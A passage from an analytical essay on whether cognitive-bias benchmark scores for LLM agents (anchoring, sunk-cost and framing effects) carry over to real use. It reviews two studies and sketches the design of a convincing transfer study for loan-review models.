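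In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) come closest to checking whether laboratory scores carry over to use. They tested the same ten models in two settings. The models answered questions about invented people and events, such as who directed a fictional symposium in 2003, using short documents that contradicted each other. In one setting the model received all the relevant documents at once, and in the other it had to search for documents and choose which to open. Xiao and Yu varied whether a document supporting the right or the wrong answer came first. They call the result anchoring, although the cue is a document's position rather than a number.

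| Model | Effect with all documents supplied (points) | Effect during search (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | +0.5 | +66.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | +45.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +7.5 | +34.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0 | +26.0 |
| GLM-5 | 0.0 | +7.6 |

The figures measure how much more often a model adopted the wrong answer when the document supporting it came first. When they supplied all the documents, Xiao and Yu detected an effect only in Qwen3-Next. During search, they detected an effect in nine of the ten models, and missing responses made the result for the tenth, Claude Fable 5, uncertain. A researcher who ran only the test with all the documents supplied would have concluded that order hardly matters, and could not have predicted that MiniMax M2.5 would be far more susceptible than GLM-5 during search.

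However, besides the need to search, the two settings differed in the documents the model saw. In the published example, three documents support the right answer and two support the wrong one, so a model that received all five could follow the majority. During search, the first page of results contained only one document for each side, and the model could make just three tool calls. If it used one to search and two to open those documents, it had a tie, and order may have mattered because nothing else could break it. GLM-5's effect was also small partly because it declined to choose an answer in 89% of its search trials. A better comparison would supply the same two conflicting documents in both settings.

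In a second experiment, Xiao and Yu tested whether earlier failed work makes a model less likely to change its approach. They gave each model a record of ten unproductive search steps or an equally long record of neutral ones. Qwen3-Next switched to a productive approach 87% of the time after the neutral record but only 23.5% after the unproductive one. Seven of the eight other models tested showed smaller drops, from 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points. Describing the work as the model's own rather than someone else's made no detectable difference. Since psychologists have linked sunk-cost bias to personal responsibility for a failing course of action, the models may instead have been continuing the pattern in the record. A standard sunk-cost vignette might therefore be a poor predictor of this failure, even though both are called sunk-cost bias.

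*Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering* includes a small test of whether answer format matters. For each of two models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers took 40 programming dilemmas in which biased wording had changed the model's choice between two options. They then removed the options and asked, "What do you suggest?" For both models, the recommendation changed in only 40% of the dilemmas.

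Some of this fall was predictable. Models' answers vary from run to run, so a set of dilemmas chosen because the answer changed once will include some where it changed by chance. The researchers also counted unclear recommendations as unchanged. The result is still a reason not to assume that a rate measured with forced choices will apply to ordinary advice.

The same study's search of developers' real ChatGPT prompts also shows that most real cues differ from those in its benchmark. Of 5,269 coding prompts, 97 (1.84%) contained an explicit cue, and 0.47% contained a framing cue, such as a request to add "more exciting" styling. These prompts had already passed an automatic filter for possible cues, so the share among all coding prompts could be lower. Only 24 of the 97 cues closely resembled those in the benchmark. None of the five hindsight cues did, because developers wrote things like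 "I should have mentioned", while the benchmark described how a project had turned out. The researchers did not measure whether the real cues made ChatGPT's answers worse.

### What a convincing transfer study would contain

Suppose a lender wants to know whether a set of anchoring tests can help it choose a model to review loan applications. Researchers should first count how often an irrelevant figure appears in past applications, and record its form and its place in the file. They would then take a random sample of these applications and make versions of each that differ only in whether the figure is high, low or absent. Experts who haven't seen the figure would decide the right recommendation for each application, so that the study could measure the model's mistakes as well as shifts in its recommendations.

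The models should read the files in the lender's actual system, with its instructions, tools and full-length documents, and they would also take the anchoring battery. Before looking at the results, the researchers would state which laboratory score they expect to predict which outcome, and how strong the relationship must be to be useful. They would repeat both measurements to estimate how reliable each one is.

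A reasonable minimum would be about 20 models, from as many families as possible. The researchers should test whether the anchoring battery improves predictions for a family they left out, over those based on general ability and ordinary accuracy at loan reviews. They should also include a framing battery in the same format. If it predicts anchoring in the loan files as well as the anchoring battery does, both batteries are probably measuring something other than anchoring, such as skill at multiple-choice questions.

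How often each cue appears in real prompts can change which model is safer. Suppose anchors shift model A's decisions by 20 percentage points and framing cues shift them by 2, while the shifts for model B are 5 and 10. A test battery that averages the two shifts gives A a score of 11 and B a score of 7.5, so B looks safer. But if 0.11% of real prompts contain an anchor and 0.47% contain a framing cue, as in the developers' filtered prompts, the average shift over all prompts is 0.031 points for A and 0.053 for B. Model A is then safer, although both averages are tiny.

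The researchers would also need to report how many final decisions changed for the worse and how much harm those mistakes caused, as well as how far the scores moved.

Such a study would take a lot of work, and a lender choosing among five models could skip it by running the loan test on all five. Validating the battery is worthwhile if the lender expects to compare many future models and can't afford expert reviews each time. Even then, the lender would need to repeat the loan test occasionally, because a relationship found in one generation of models may not hold in the next.
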